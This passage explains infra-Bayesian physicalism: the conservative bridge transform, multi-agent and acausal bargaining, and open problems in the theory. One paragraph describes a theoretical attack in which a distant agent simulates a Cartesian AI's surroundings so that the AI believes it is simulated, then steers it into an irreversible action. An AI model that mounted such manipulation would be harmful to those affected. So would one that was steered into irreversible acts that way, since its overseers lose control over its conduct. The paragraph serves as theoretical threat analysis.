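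*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, which keeps the distributions under which the physical world determines as little as possible, along with whatever else consistency requires. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. An agent can now be sure that some programs aren't running, and can prefer that they don't run. It can also weigh what happens to several copies in many different ways. But if Alice cares whether her copies suffer, she is again vulnerable to threats against them.

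Even in the new version, if one program's output decides whether another program runs, the universe must also run the first program. Suppose Bob offers to simulate a paradise if and only if A demands 40. He can't keep this offer unless the universe runs A.

The conservative transform also has a drawback. Adding information to a hypothesis should only rule possibilities out, but under this transform it can introduce one that the vaguer hypothesis excluded. In the universe with Firm and no machine for Alice, a hypothesis that leaves A's output open implies that A isn't running. If we add that A outputs 40, only one list is left, and the transformed hypothesis implies that the universe runs A.

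### Bargaining between physicalist agents

Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory agrees with the Cartesian one in ordinary cases, where the environment responds only to what the agent has actually done and nobody simulates the agent in situations that never arise. In these cases, a selfish physicalist expects the same loss from each policy as a Cartesian agent. The two can disagree when Bob simulates Alice in a situation that doesn't occur, because if Alice is a selfish physicalist, she treats what happens in the simulation as happening to her.

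No comparable results exist for several physicalist agents bargaining with each other. Nobody has proved that they reach an equilibrium or avoid wasteful deals, or even that each can secure some minimum payoff. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she had no good solution yet for situations with several agents, and her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), lists such guarantees as a goal. Results about how well a single physicalist agent learns are also missing, and *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this the biggest gap in the theory.

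Kosoy doubts that reading source code requires physicalism. She thinks a model of several interacting Cartesian agents is "probably going to be fine", because infra-Bayesian agents can already plan for opponents that predict them. The bargaining problem is unsolved for both Cartesian and physicalist agents, so this is a judgement about where to look for a solution.

Kosoy makes an exception for *acausal bargaining*, in which two agents strike a deal without any contact. Suppose Alice likes apples but lives in a universe better for growing bananas, while Bob likes bananas but lives in one better for apples. If each can work out that the other exists and how the other reasons, each can grow the fruit the other likes. Both gain if they care about fruit they will never see. If Alice is a Cartesian agent, her hypotheses describe only her own observations, and Bob never appears in those. A physicalist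 hypothesis can include both universes and the programs running in them. But Alice and Bob would still have to agree on how many apples a banana is worth, and the theory doesn't include a method for doing so.

A distant agent might also cheat by simulating the surroundings of a Cartesian AI, as Kosoy and Appel describe. The simulation can present the AI's observations very directly, whereas ordinary physics needs complicated bridge rules to locate the AI's camera. An AI that prefers simple hypotheses may therefore become almost certain that it is in the simulation, and the distant agent can use this to steer it into an irreversible action. For physicalist agents, ordinary physics doesn't carry the added complexity of bridge rules, so the false hypothesis has less of an advantage, though such attacks remain possible.

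As described earlier, Kosoy hopes that agents that meet once and can read each other's code could do most of their bargaining in thought beforehand. Nobody has turned this into a precise conjecture, for Cartesian or physicalist agents. Physicalist agents would face an extra complication, because to bargain with Bob in thought, Alice has to work out what his program would do, and by the standard of the bridge transform this may already amount to running it.
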